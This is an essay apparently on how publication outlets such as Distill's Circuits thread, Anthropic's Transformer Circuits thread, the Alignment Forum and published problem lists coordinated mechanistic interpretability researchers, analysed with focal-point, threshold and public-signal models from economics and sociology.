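# How publication threads, forums and problem lists coordinated interpretability researchers

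## The research field and the outlets that served it

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The name also refers to the community that does this work. Engineers train a network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and a person who can read all of those numbers still does not know how the network gets from a photograph to the word "car". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, defines the work as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Practitioners compare it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program.

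### Features and circuits

InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in one of the middle layers whose output rises when the photograph shows a car, and traces the rise to earlier neurons that respond to wheels and windows. The weights from these neurons raise the car neuron's total when windows appear in the upper part of the patch of image it covers and wheels appear in the lower part, which is roughly how a car looks.

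A feature is a property of the input, such as "wheel", "window" or "car", that some number inside the network tracks. That number is often the output of a single neuron, but it can also be a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer, which is why researchers call features "directions". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, so wheel, window, car and the links between them form a small circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons V and weighted connections E, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that carries out one coherent piece of the computation.

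Researchers can test a claim about a circuit by predicting what will happen when they change its weights. If the account of the car neuron is right, deleting the wheel weights should weaken its response to cars. Olah and colleagues went further with neurons that respond to curves. They set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

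In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. Olah and colleagues call this "superposition" and suspect that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. It makes circuits hard to read, because a single link between two neurons with five unrelated meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. Much of the field's later effort went into untangling these mixtures, above all with sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sparse combination of many features, and hope that each feature has a readable meaning.

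Olah and colleagues conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They admitted that their evidence was thin. It consisted of a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, that recurred in several vision models. The conjecture matters for how the field organises itself. If it holds, researchers who analyse different networks are adding to one catalogue. If it mostly fails, Olah and colleagues thought, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society. Someone would then have to choose those models.

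### The position around 2020

Olah and colleagues borrowed a term from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and called interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" because its researchers did not yet agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge results. Some with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while others from the study of human-computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues proposed to study a network the way a biologist studies an organism and to make small, falsifiable claims about it. They also noticed some anxiety among their peers that the rest of machine learning did not take the work seriously.

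Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. Those methods highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and scepticism about them was growing. Natural language processing researchers already had their own community for studying the insides of language models, with a workshop called BlackboxNLP since 2018, but they had little contact with the mechanistic interpretability researchers.

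It is hard to say how many people did mechanistic work in 2020. *Zoom In* had six authors, all at OpenAI, who thanked a researcher at DeepMind, neuroscientists who had warned them about weak methods, and members of a public chat channel. This range suggests how scattered the interested people were. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found isolated works between 2010 and 2022, then 23 in 2024. "Interpretable machine learning" alone returned 960 for 2024. The small counts understate the work, since the index does not cover the blogs and forums where most of the early work appeared and many relevant papers never used the phrase, but a newcomer searching the usual academic sources would still have found almost nothing.

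The field had no conference of its own, and its first workshop at a large machine learning conference was held at ICML in 2024. By then, researchers had been finding one another by other means for four years.

### The outlets

**Distill** was a peer-reviewed web journal for machine learning, built around interactive diagrams that a PDF cannot hold. Carter and Olah (2017) announced it on Google's research blog on 20 March 2017, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. The journal's front page, however, gives its years as 2016 to 2021. According to Y Combinator's launch notice, volunteers edited the journal, and outside authors could submit both original research and expository articles.

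The Circuits thread, a series of linked articles on one research programme, ran in Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. OpenAI researchers led the thread, which collected short articles and critical commentary by invitation. The discussion behind it took place in Distill's Slack workspace, which interested readers were welcome to join.

Anthropic, an AI company to which several of those researchers moved, has run the **Transformer Circuits thread** since December 2021. It is named after the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The site publishes long papers alongside informal notes, exercises, videos and descriptions of tools. Most contributors are Anthropic staff, and by 2026 contributors also included participants in the company's fellows programme.

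The team that runs LessWrong, an older discussion site, opened the **AI Alignment Forum** in 2018 for posts on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, but almost anyone can post on LessWrong, and moderators can promote posts from LessWrong to the Forum. A LessWrong post titled *Zoom In* recommended the Distill article of the same name soon after it came out and praised its claims as ones "upon which you might actually be able to build a field".

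Chat groups on Discord and Slack grew around the forums, and some had reading groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe estimate that until mid-2023 most mechanistic work circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely reached academic venues.

**Problem lists** are collections of unanswered questions that researchers publish for others to work on. Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, posted a list of 200 on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and other institutions.

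Two newer venues started when the field already had many people. The Alignment Journal is a peer-reviewed, philanthropically funded journal for research on aligning AI with human values. According to the journal, its staff began by inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Mirror publishes studies in AI interpretability at scale on the open web, for human readers and for AI systems that may learn from them. Its stated aims, which The Living Library reprints, include scaling up the routine, incremental work that human readers have little time for.

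### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Carter and Olah announce Distill |
| 2018 | Language researchers hold the first BlackboxNLP workshop; the LessWrong team opens the Alignment Forum |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues open the Circuits thread on Distill |
| April 2021 | The Circuits thread ends |
| July 2021 | Distill's editors announce a one-year hiatus, which becomes indefinite |
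| December 2021 | Anthropic starts the Transformer Circuits thread with a mathematical framework for small transformers |
| September 2022 | Anthropic publishes *Toy Models of Superposition* on its thread |
| December 2022 | Nanda posts 200 open problems |
| May 2023 | Anthropic adds informal "Circuits Updates" to its thread |
| October 2023 | Anthropic reports readable features from a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer |
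| July 2024 | ICML hosts the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference |
| September 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues publish their list of open problems |
| December 2025 | A second workshop, at NeurIPS, draws over 600 people |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's thread carries a new paper on the representations its Claude models can report on |
| October 2026 | The Alignment Journal's planned opening to all authors |

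Lee and Arcuschin Moreno give the attendance figure in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, again at ICML. They planned it around a dispute between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, so the large attendance has not brought agreement on method. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, gives the date of the latest paper. By then, Anthropic's thread had outlasted Distill. The thread still includes informal notes, and in the June edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

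### Focal points and critical mass

A focal point is an option people converge on without agreeing to, because each expects the others to notice it too. If two friends lose each other in a railway station and their phones are dead, both may walk to the big clock. It is no better a place to stand than the ticket office, but each friend thinks the other will probably go there.

A student who wanted to study the internals of a neural network in 2020 had dozens of networks to choose from, and InceptionV1 was an ageing model that was not obviously the right one. But a reader of the Circuits thread knew that its other readers had seen the same pictures of the same neurons, so a result about InceptionV1 would reach people who could check it and use it. Shared reading can also lead researchers to adopt the same method or vocabulary without anyone issuing instructions.

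Critical mass is the number of participants above which a field keeps attracting people without further outside support. A newcomer needs colleagues who will read the work, someone to supervise it and eventually a job, and each person who joins makes these a little easier for the next to find. Below the threshold, too few people arrive to replace those who leave, and the field shrinks once the grants or the volunteer editors run out. Nobody can determine the threshold in advance, and a field supported by generous grants can look self-sustaining when it isn't.

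A focal point can coordinate existing researchers without attracting new ones, and a field can grow quickly while its members work on unrelated things. Mechanistic interpretability had reasons to grow besides coordination. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to excitement over large language models, worry that such models could endanger humanity, millions of dollars in grants and a training programme that brought in people from outside machine learning. Distill's editors came to doubt that a journal was the right form for their work, according to its hiatus notice (Distill, 2021).

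One question is whether these outlets coordinated the field, in the sense that researchers chose problems and methods they would not otherwise have chosen. Another is whether someone with a budget and a plan could deliberately do the same for another young field. Even if the outlets did coordinate interpretability research, a funder may not be able to do this elsewhere, because Distill and the Circuits thread came from a few people with unusual skills who wanted to publish a particular kind of article.

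## How a public reference point aligns researchers' choices

### Focal points in experiments

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the focal point in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He had asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of them chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* describes a similar game in which two people each name a positive whole number and win a reward if the numbers match. Both typically name 1, although they have infinitely many numbers to choose from.

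As with meeting at the clock in the railway station, neither answer is inherently better than the alternatives, so each player needs a clue to, in Schelling's words, "what the other expects him to be expected to do".

In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden distinguished two ways an option can stand out. An option has primary salience if many people pick it without thinking about anyone else, perhaps because they like it or have heard of it. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to have primary salience for others. Experimenters measure both by asking participants to pick any item from a list and then guess what another participant picked.

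Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, used this method on undergraduates in San Diego and had other groups play for a match. Each player shuffled three cards, so that pairs couldn't match by both picking the first one, and won $5 for choosing the same card as an anonymous partner. When the cards read James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin (two obscure American presidents and a Chinese city), 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When they read Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices split 33%, 29% and 38%. Gneezy and Rottenstreich scored each game by dividing the probability that two random participants matched by the probability of a match if one had chosen at random. The obscure set scored 1.41 and the famous set 0.98, which is no better than chance.

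The students could see that Shanghai was the odd one out, since 92% of another group chose it when asked to pick the item unlike the others. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that people faced with obscure names look for a rule that would work for both players, while famous names tempt them to guess which is the most famous, a question with no good answer when all three are famous. They also describe an earlier experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which two groups did better, matching fairly well by different rules. Dutch participants who saw Mannheim listed with four capital cities tended to choose Mannheim because it was different, and English participants with a similar list tended to choose Paris because it was famous.

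In a young research field, one outlet that everybody knows can lead researchers to choose the same problem, but three equally famous outlets with different recommendations may coordinate them little better than none. People trained in different traditions may also each find a focal point that the others overlook.

Grand Central suits both strangers equally well, but Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, examined what happens when the players' interests differ slightly. In one game, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student could each go to the Sears Tower or to the less famous AT&T Building across the street. According to the instructions in the *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*, each player in the equal version got an imaginary $100 if both went to the same building. In the unequal version, Player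 1 got $100 and Player 2 got $110 if they met at the Sears Tower, and the amounts were reversed at the AT&T Building. Players who went to different buildings got nothing. In a second game, players chose between X and Y for real money. If their choices matched, each got $5 in the equal version, while one got $5 and the other $6 in the unequal version.

With equal payoffs, players often matched on the option with the more salient label. With slightly unequal payoffs, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match, although each player stood to lose far more by missing the other than by accepting the smaller prize. Crawford and colleagues used a "level-k" model, in which players reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose Player 1 expects Player 2 to go to the Sears Tower, where Player 2 earns more, and so goes there too. If Player 2 reasons the same way about Player 1, Player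 2 goes to the AT&T Building, and they miss each other. Raising the stakes does not seem to prevent these failures, since Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes increased matching on the salient label only when payoffs were equal.

Researchers seldom gain equally from a shared choice. Someone who has spent five years on image classifiers would like the field to converge on them, while a linguist would prefer language models. Both might gain from either choice, but a famous article favouring one could still fail to persuade the other researcher. However, the participants in these experiments had one try and could not talk, whereas researchers can watch what their colleagues take up over the years and change their minds.

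### Thresholds and critical mass

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes situations in which each person chooses between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, and the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A rioter's risk of arrest, for instance, falls as the crowd grows. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before she does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used riots as his running example because they are colourful, but he meant the model to apply equally to strikes, the adoption of birth control and walking out of boring lectures.

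In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow the first person, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

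Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and s(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

s(t + 1) = F(s(t)),

because the people who take part in the next period are those whose thresholds the current crowd satisfies. Participation settles at a share where F(s) = s.

This defines critical mass exactly as a share s* at which F(s*) = s*, with F(s) < s just below s* and F(s) > s just above it. If participation starts slightly below s*, fewer people are content to stay than are already there, so participation shrinks. If it starts slightly above, participation grows until it reaches the next share at which F(s) = s. On a graph, s* is where the curve of F crosses the diagonal from below.

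Suppose each of 100 people takes part only if the number of participants reaches their threshold, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Without intervention, participation settles at about one person. The critical mass is a little over 14. If a funder pays 13 people to take part and then withdraws, participation falls to about 12, then 9, then 5, and ends near one. If the funder pays 15 instead, participation rises to 16, 18, 24 and 48 and then includes almost everyone. Nobody could have predicted that two extra recruits would make this difference without knowing everyone's threshold.

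Granovetter found a similar jump when he kept the mean threshold at 25 and varied the spread. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, no more than six or so people join the riot. Just above that value, nearly all 100 do, because enough people have low thresholds to set off the rest. The average person is equally reluctant in both cases, so Granovetter warned that the final numbers don't reveal how keen individuals were. The same warning applies to the history of any field, where rapid growth may reflect widespread enthusiasm or just a few people who happened to have the right thresholds.

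Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%, who would join next. More than half of the crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

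People also give more weight to some participants than to others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and stays out. If 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and she counts each friend twice, the rioters make up 63 of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. A chat group could have the same effect on a student who knows few people in a field, since a dozen active acquaintances can make a small field look busy. But in Granovetter's simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships usually stopped the riot at one person.

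### The weight of a public signal

Granovetter's model concerns whether people join. Researchers must also decide how far to trust an influential article when it conflicts with their own experience. Morris and Shin (2002) studied this choice in *Social Value of Public Information*, with financial markets in mind, where traders watch both the central bank and one another.

Suppose each researcher must decide how many months of the coming year to spend on a new method. The method merits θ months, a number nobody knows. An article in an outlet that everyone reads gives an estimate y = θ + η, where η is the article's error. The article is a public signal, meaning that each researcher sees it and knows that the others see it. Researcher i's own pilot experiments give a private estimate x_i = θ + ε_i, where ε_i is its error, and the others do not see this estimate. The errors are independent and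 normally distributed with mean zero. Let a be the precision of the article's estimate and b the precision of each private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

If researcher i spends m_i months, her payoff is

u_i = −(1 − r)(m_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄).

Here L_i is the average squared distance between her choice and everybody else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the whole group. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the coordination motive, or how much she cares about being near the others compared with being right. Subtracting L̄ makes coordination a contest, so those who stay close to the crowd gain what the stragglers lose. Her best choice is

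m_i = (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(M),

where M is the average choice in the group and E_i is her expectation given what she has seen.

To solve this, suppose that everyone puts some weight k on the private estimate and 1 − k on the article. In a large group the private errors cancel, so M = kθ + (1 − k)y. Her best estimate of θ is (ay + bx_i)/(a + b). Putting both into the equation for m_i and collecting the terms in x_i gives k = b(1 − r + rk)/(a + b), and hence k = b(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r)). The weight on the public signal is the remainder:

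w = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Morris and Shin prove that there is no other equilibrium.

With a = 1 and b = 4, each researcher's own evidence is four times as precise as the article. Without a coordination motive, the article gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. With a coordination motive of r = 0.75, it gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5. Suppose the article suggests spending 7 months on the method and a researcher's own experiments suggest 5. She would spend 5.4 months if she cared only about being right, but she spends 6 because she also cares about coordinating with the others.

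The extra weight on the article's figure comes from researchers guessing what their colleagues will estimate. Her own best estimate is 5.4 months. She expects her colleagues' average estimate to be higher, about 5.7, because they have all seen the article's figure of 7 and she can only infer their private results from her own evidence. She expects them, in turn, to guess that their colleagues' average is even closer to 7. Each further round of guessing moves closer to the article's figure, because the article is the only information they all share. This is rational, since each researcher does the best she can given what the others are doing.

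Whether this is good for the group depends on how far, on average, people end up from θ. Morris and Shin leave the coordination contest out of this calculation because its gains and losses cancel. The average squared error is

w²/a + (1 − w)²/b = [a + b(1 − r)²] / [a + b(1 − r)]².

Differentiating with respect to a shows that a more precise article makes the error *larger* when

a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

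The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one half, so improving the article can do harm only if people care more about matching one another than about being right. When r = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.125, so with b = 4, improving the article does harm until its precision reaches 0.5.

| Precision of the article (a) | Weight on the article | Average squared error | Error with no coordination motive |
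|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no article) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.170 | 0.125 |

At a = 1, a more precise article would help, but the group would have done better with no article. The group does as well as it would on private evidence alone only once the article's precision reaches b(2r − 1), which is 2 here. These figures leave out another harm that Morris and Shin describe: if private evidence takes effort to collect, people who expect to follow the public signal have less reason to collect it. For example, a student who is going to adopt the fashionable method anyway may skip the pilot experiments that would have shown its faults.

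Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of a private signal. For r = 5/8 or 7/8, the threshold is nearly eleven times. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any single trader. If the two signals are equally precise, people always do better with the public signal than without it.

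Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply to Svensson, accepted his conclusions but noted that the threshold b(2r − 1) approaches b as r approaches 1. At r = 0.95, for instance, a public signal has to be at least 90% as precise as a private one to be better than no public signal. They also analyzed a case in which private and public signals share a common error, as they would if everyone had absorbed flawed conventional wisdom. In that case, a public announcement that used all the available evidence could leave people worse off than one that ignored the part affected by that error.

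Svensson's argument applies fairly well to interpretability. The people who wrote for Distill and later for Anthropic's thread had spent more time studying the inside of neural networks than nearly all of their readers, so it is hard to believe that their judgement was eight times noisier than a typical reader's. The argument applies less well to forecasts. Nobody in 2020 had good evidence about which methods would matter five years later, and writers usually favour the methods they invented. Readers who learned the subject from those articles also share the writers' errors, which is the case that worried Morris and colleagues.

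### Four functions of an outlet

An outlet can coordinate researchers through four functions, and each changes a different part of these models.

An article or list that points to a problem and explains why it matters gives readers evidence about θ, and the more careful it is, the higher its precision a. Newcomers gain most from this. Someone with no experience in the field has a private precision b of zero, so they give the article a weight of 1 however strong the coordination motive is. Morris and Shin show that a more precise public signal always helps a group whose members have no private evidence.

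A public reference point can let researchers know that others have read the same thing. Suppose a researcher comes across the article from the numerical example and believes that nobody else has seen it. She gives it a weight of 0.2, because the others will follow their private evidence and on average choose θ. If everyone has read the same article and knows that the others have, she gives it 0.5. Morris and Shin cite the political scientist Michael Chwe, who found that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach very large audiences, especially for goods that people use socially. Buyers of such goods want to know that others have seen the advertisement. For the same reason, fifty private emails recommending a problem should have less effect than one post that all fifty people read and know the others read.

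An outlet can also make it easier to start. Released code, exercises and worked examples make people willing to join for a smaller benefit, which lowers their thresholds in Granovetter's sense. In the group of 100 with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, participation without outside help stayed at about one. If easier entry lowers everyone's threshold by 5, the few people willing to start are enough to bring in the others step by step, and participation rises to nearly 100.

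Finally, it can confer credit. A student who spends a year on an unusual problem needs something to show an employer or a funder, such as an invited article or a prominent post. If only work on the problems the outlet promotes earns this credit, the coordination motive r rises. In the numerical example, raising r from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the weight on the article from 0.5 to 0.71 and the average squared error from 0.31 to 0.53. Credit for careful work on any problem would not raise r.

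An outlet may perform only some of these functions. A bare list of questions identifies problems without making any of them easier to start, while a tutorial can help researchers get started without suggesting what to work on.

### Rewards for novelty

In Morris and Shin's model, researchers always gain by staying near the others. Real researchers also gain by being first, and the tenth paper to report the same finding gains its writers very little. Morris and Shin briefly consider people who want to differ from the crowd, whose best choice is m_i = E_i(θ) − pE_i(M), with p positive. The article's share of the total weight is then a/(a + b(1 + p)). With a = 1, b = 4 and p = 0.75, that share is 0.125, less than the 0.2 its precision warrants, because people exaggerate their private evidence to stand apart. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan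 (2007) find more generally that complementarity, where an action benefits each person more when others take it too, makes behaviour more sensitive to public information.

Researchers often have both motives. A researcher wants others to use her model, tools and vocabulary so that they can check her results and build on them, but she also wants her results to be new. The Circuits thread suited both motives because its readers could all study InceptionV1 while each examined a different group of neurons. Sparse autoencoders may also have spread partly because anyone could apply the shared method to a layer or model that nobody had examined. A focal point that lets researchers make separate discoveries should attract more people than one that has them all competing to find the same answer.

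Researchers also benefit from making the same choices as others, and Morris and Shin's welfare measure leaves this benefit out. In their coordination game, one trader's gain is another's loss, but two researchers who use the same model can both gain by reusing each other's code and catching each other's mistakes. Svensson notes that an earlier paper by Angeletos and Pavan found that better public information raises welfare when investment has increasing returns, which seems closer to how a small research field works.

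However, a field may need its members to disagree. Morris and Shin also consider a planner who cares only about how close the group's *average* choice is to θ. With 100 researchers, b = 4 and no article, the private errors largely cancel and the average has an expected squared error of 1/400. With an article of precision 1 and a weight of 0.5 on it, the expected squared error is about 1/4, because everyone shares the article's error and averaging doesn't remove it. The example exaggerates the danger, since researchers' private errors are never fully independent, and Morris and Shin themselves call it simplistic. But a field that has to find out which of several methods works loses something when its members stop trusting their own experiments.

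## Distill and its Circuits thread, 2016 to 2021

### Credit for explanations

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, started Distill because they wanted academics to get credit for explaining things. They thought machine learning researchers were publishing results much faster than anyone was making sense of them, and they called the backlog "research debt". Conferences and journals published PDFs, which cannot hold interactive diagrams, so someone who spent months building one for an important method had little to show a hiring committee. The editors complained on Distill's overview page that researchers often got no credit for such work unless they wrapped it in "proxy papers", which multiplied the effort.

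Their remedy was a journal that looked official enough for universities to take seriously. Distill had a registered serial number, gave each article a DOI (a permanent identifier used in citations) and appeared in Google Scholar. The editors also adopted the usual rule against publishing the same work twice. Their guide for authors excluded anything substantially similar to a formal publication elsewhere, because they didn't want readers to see a Distill article as the blog post that accompanies a "real" paper. The first articles came out in September 2016, some months before the formal launch, which is why the journal has two starting dates.

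A prize, separate from the journal, was also open to work published elsewhere. According to Distill's prize page, each award was to be $10,000, from a $125,000 endowment funded by DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. Good Ventures' *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records that Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 from its programme on risks from advanced AI because it thought institutions rarely supported this kind of work. DeepMind (2017) also supplied a member of the journal's steering committee.

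The editors reported that they had received 59 submissions for the prize but had not yet awarded it (Distill, 2018). Several entries were lecture series many hours long, which the editors had no good way to judge, and they blamed part of the delay on their own perfectionism. They hoped to name the winners by Thanksgiving.

In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 26 authors on Distill's first ten articles and found that 21 worked for Google. Twelve were editors of the journal. Google owned the web domain, and Anderson could find no legal record of the "independent organization" that Carter and Olah had announced. He emailed the editors to ask about it, got no reply, and was tempted to dismiss Distill as "a corporate vanity journal".

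Anderson was counting bylines, though, and six of the twelve were Olah's and five were Carter's. Distill's front page lists 15 different people as authors of those ten articles. Three of them were editors, which is still a lot for a small journal. Olah and Carter later wrote a smaller share of the articles. One or both of them co-wrote 8 of the 12 articles published by August 2018, and 5 of the 18 articles and threads that followed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education blogger, replied to Anderson that people already took Distill seriously and that the other scholarly publications needed to adapt.

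Anderson's more serious objection was that proper evaluation has to come from people independent of the work's source. Distill could not offer much independence, because few people both understood machine learning and cared about interactive diagrams. It did, however, let outsiders see how it reached its decisions.

### How an article got made

An author wrote a complete article as a web page using Distill's template, put it in a GitHub repository, and emailed the editors. According to the submission guide, the editors took one to four weeks to decide whether the article was a plausible fit. Peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers considered whether the article advanced the research community's discussion, whether it communicated outstandingly well, and whether the author made high-level claims that matched the results and was open about weaknesses.

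Distill conducted its reviews in GitHub "issues", discussion tickets attached to a repository. When it published an article, it also made the repository public, so readers could see the reviews, the replies and every earlier draft. If Distill rejected an article, its authors could choose whether to release the reviews. After publication, readers could open new issues, and if an author ignored a significant one, the editors could display it in the article's margin. Readers also sent in corrections, from typo fixes to thorough edits.

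The guide warned authors to expect to spend more than 100 hours on an article. Most researchers had no training in design, so in the early years the editors, who were volunteers with research jobs, redrew diagrams, rewrote prose and taught authors how to do both. Distill's 2018 report put this help at 20 to 80 hours per article, and the editors later recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early ones. If each of the first 12 articles had needed 20 to 80 hours, the total would have been 240 to 960 hours, not counting any time spent on articles the editors turned down.

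In 2018, the editors dropped their mentorship policy and said they would judge submissions as they arrived, but they do not seem to have done so. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, described writing an article with Olah that came out well after the change. The article explains how a learning program estimates the value of a situation by merging the experiences that pass through it. Greydanus threw the draft away and started again a couple of times, and said the editors "spent a lot of time teaching me". He estimated that a Distill article takes about twice as long to write and to review as a conference paper. He was glad he had done it and recommended it to others.

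Distill gave readers articles they could interact with. One early article lets readers experiment with t-SNE, a method for drawing data with hundreds of dimensions as a flat picture, and see when its pictures mislead. A typical paper that uses t-SNE shows the picture from one choice of settings. Oderinwale (2025) points out in *Distilling Research at Scale* that such a paper rarely explains why its writers chose the method or how it compares with others.

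Gabriel Goh wrote an article on momentum, a technique that speeds up training by carrying part of each adjustment over into the next. While turning his mental picture into an interactive diagram, he found gaps in his own thinking. The editors took this as evidence that a good explanation is part of the research rather than polish applied afterwards.

Later articles included notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and change the code behind a diagram without installing anything. By August 2018, the journal had passed a million readers, and over 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed an article with a notebook link. That is a large number of people to try out research results. A typical paper has no such figure to report, because testing it takes so much more work than reading it.

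### The Circuits thread

In the 2018 report, the editors also worried that publishing only polished articles gave researchers a reason to hold back early results, a problem they did not yet know how to address. They eventually responded with the thread, a format that let researchers publish short pieces on one narrow topic while the work was still going on. Distill planned to try two threads before judging the format. One was on systems that organise themselves from simple local rules, and the other was Circuits, which opened in March 2020.

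The Circuits thread was about InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. The organisers wanted to go through the neurons one by one, which was too much work for one person but perhaps not for a group. A whole network is too large a topic for a short article, but a single family of neurons is about the right size, so contributors could split up the work by family without getting in each other's way.

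The opening essay, *Zoom In*, claimed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues deliberately stated these three claims more strongly than their evidence allowed. Their model was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, and Schwann's theory was useful even though the third, that cells form the way crystals do, "turned out to be horribly wrong". In Morris and Shin's terms, Olah and colleagues were sending a public signal and telling readers not to rely on its precision.

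The essay also showed how to check a claim about a neuron. Its main example was a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle, and it gave seven kinds of evidence for this:

- Images that a computer generates to excite one of the neurons as much as possible contain curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the right angle.
- It responds to artificial drawings of curves and very little to straight lines or sharp corners.
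- If someone gradually rotates one of those photographs, the neuron stops responding and the next member of the family takes over.
- The weights leading into the neuron spell out a method for finding curves.
- The later neurons that use its output respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- A version that the researchers built by hand behaves much like the original.

None of the seven tests is specific to curves. Olah and colleagues reused them, with small changes, on a family of neurons that respond when one side of an image patch is finely detailed and the other side is smooth. Nobody had predicted these "high-low frequency detectors", which probably help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Other researchers could start from the same tests when investigating their own neurons. But most of the tests show only what a neuron responds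 to in the cases someone thought to try, and Olah and colleagues conceded that they could miss a rare second trigger.

The thread's #circuits channel in Distill's Slack workspace was open to any reader. People could propose articles there, and newcomers who didn't know where to begin could ask for a small project. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and if they disagreed, an editor with no part in the thread decided. Olah and colleagues thanked three members of the channel by name for detailed feedback on *Zoom In*, and said they looked forward to one of them, Stefan Sietzen, contributing to later articles.

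By April 2021 the thread had nine articles. *Curve Circuits* (2021) presents the handmade curve detectors in full and compares them with the natural ones over a range of curvatures and angles. Distill's front page credits nine authors for the whole thread. Six of them wrote *Zoom In*, and Sietzen is not on the list. The thread's rules allowed outsiders to contribute, but a small team wrote nearly all of it. Author lists miss people who learned the method in the channel and used it elsewhere. They may have been the more important group, but they left the least evidence.

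### A name for the work

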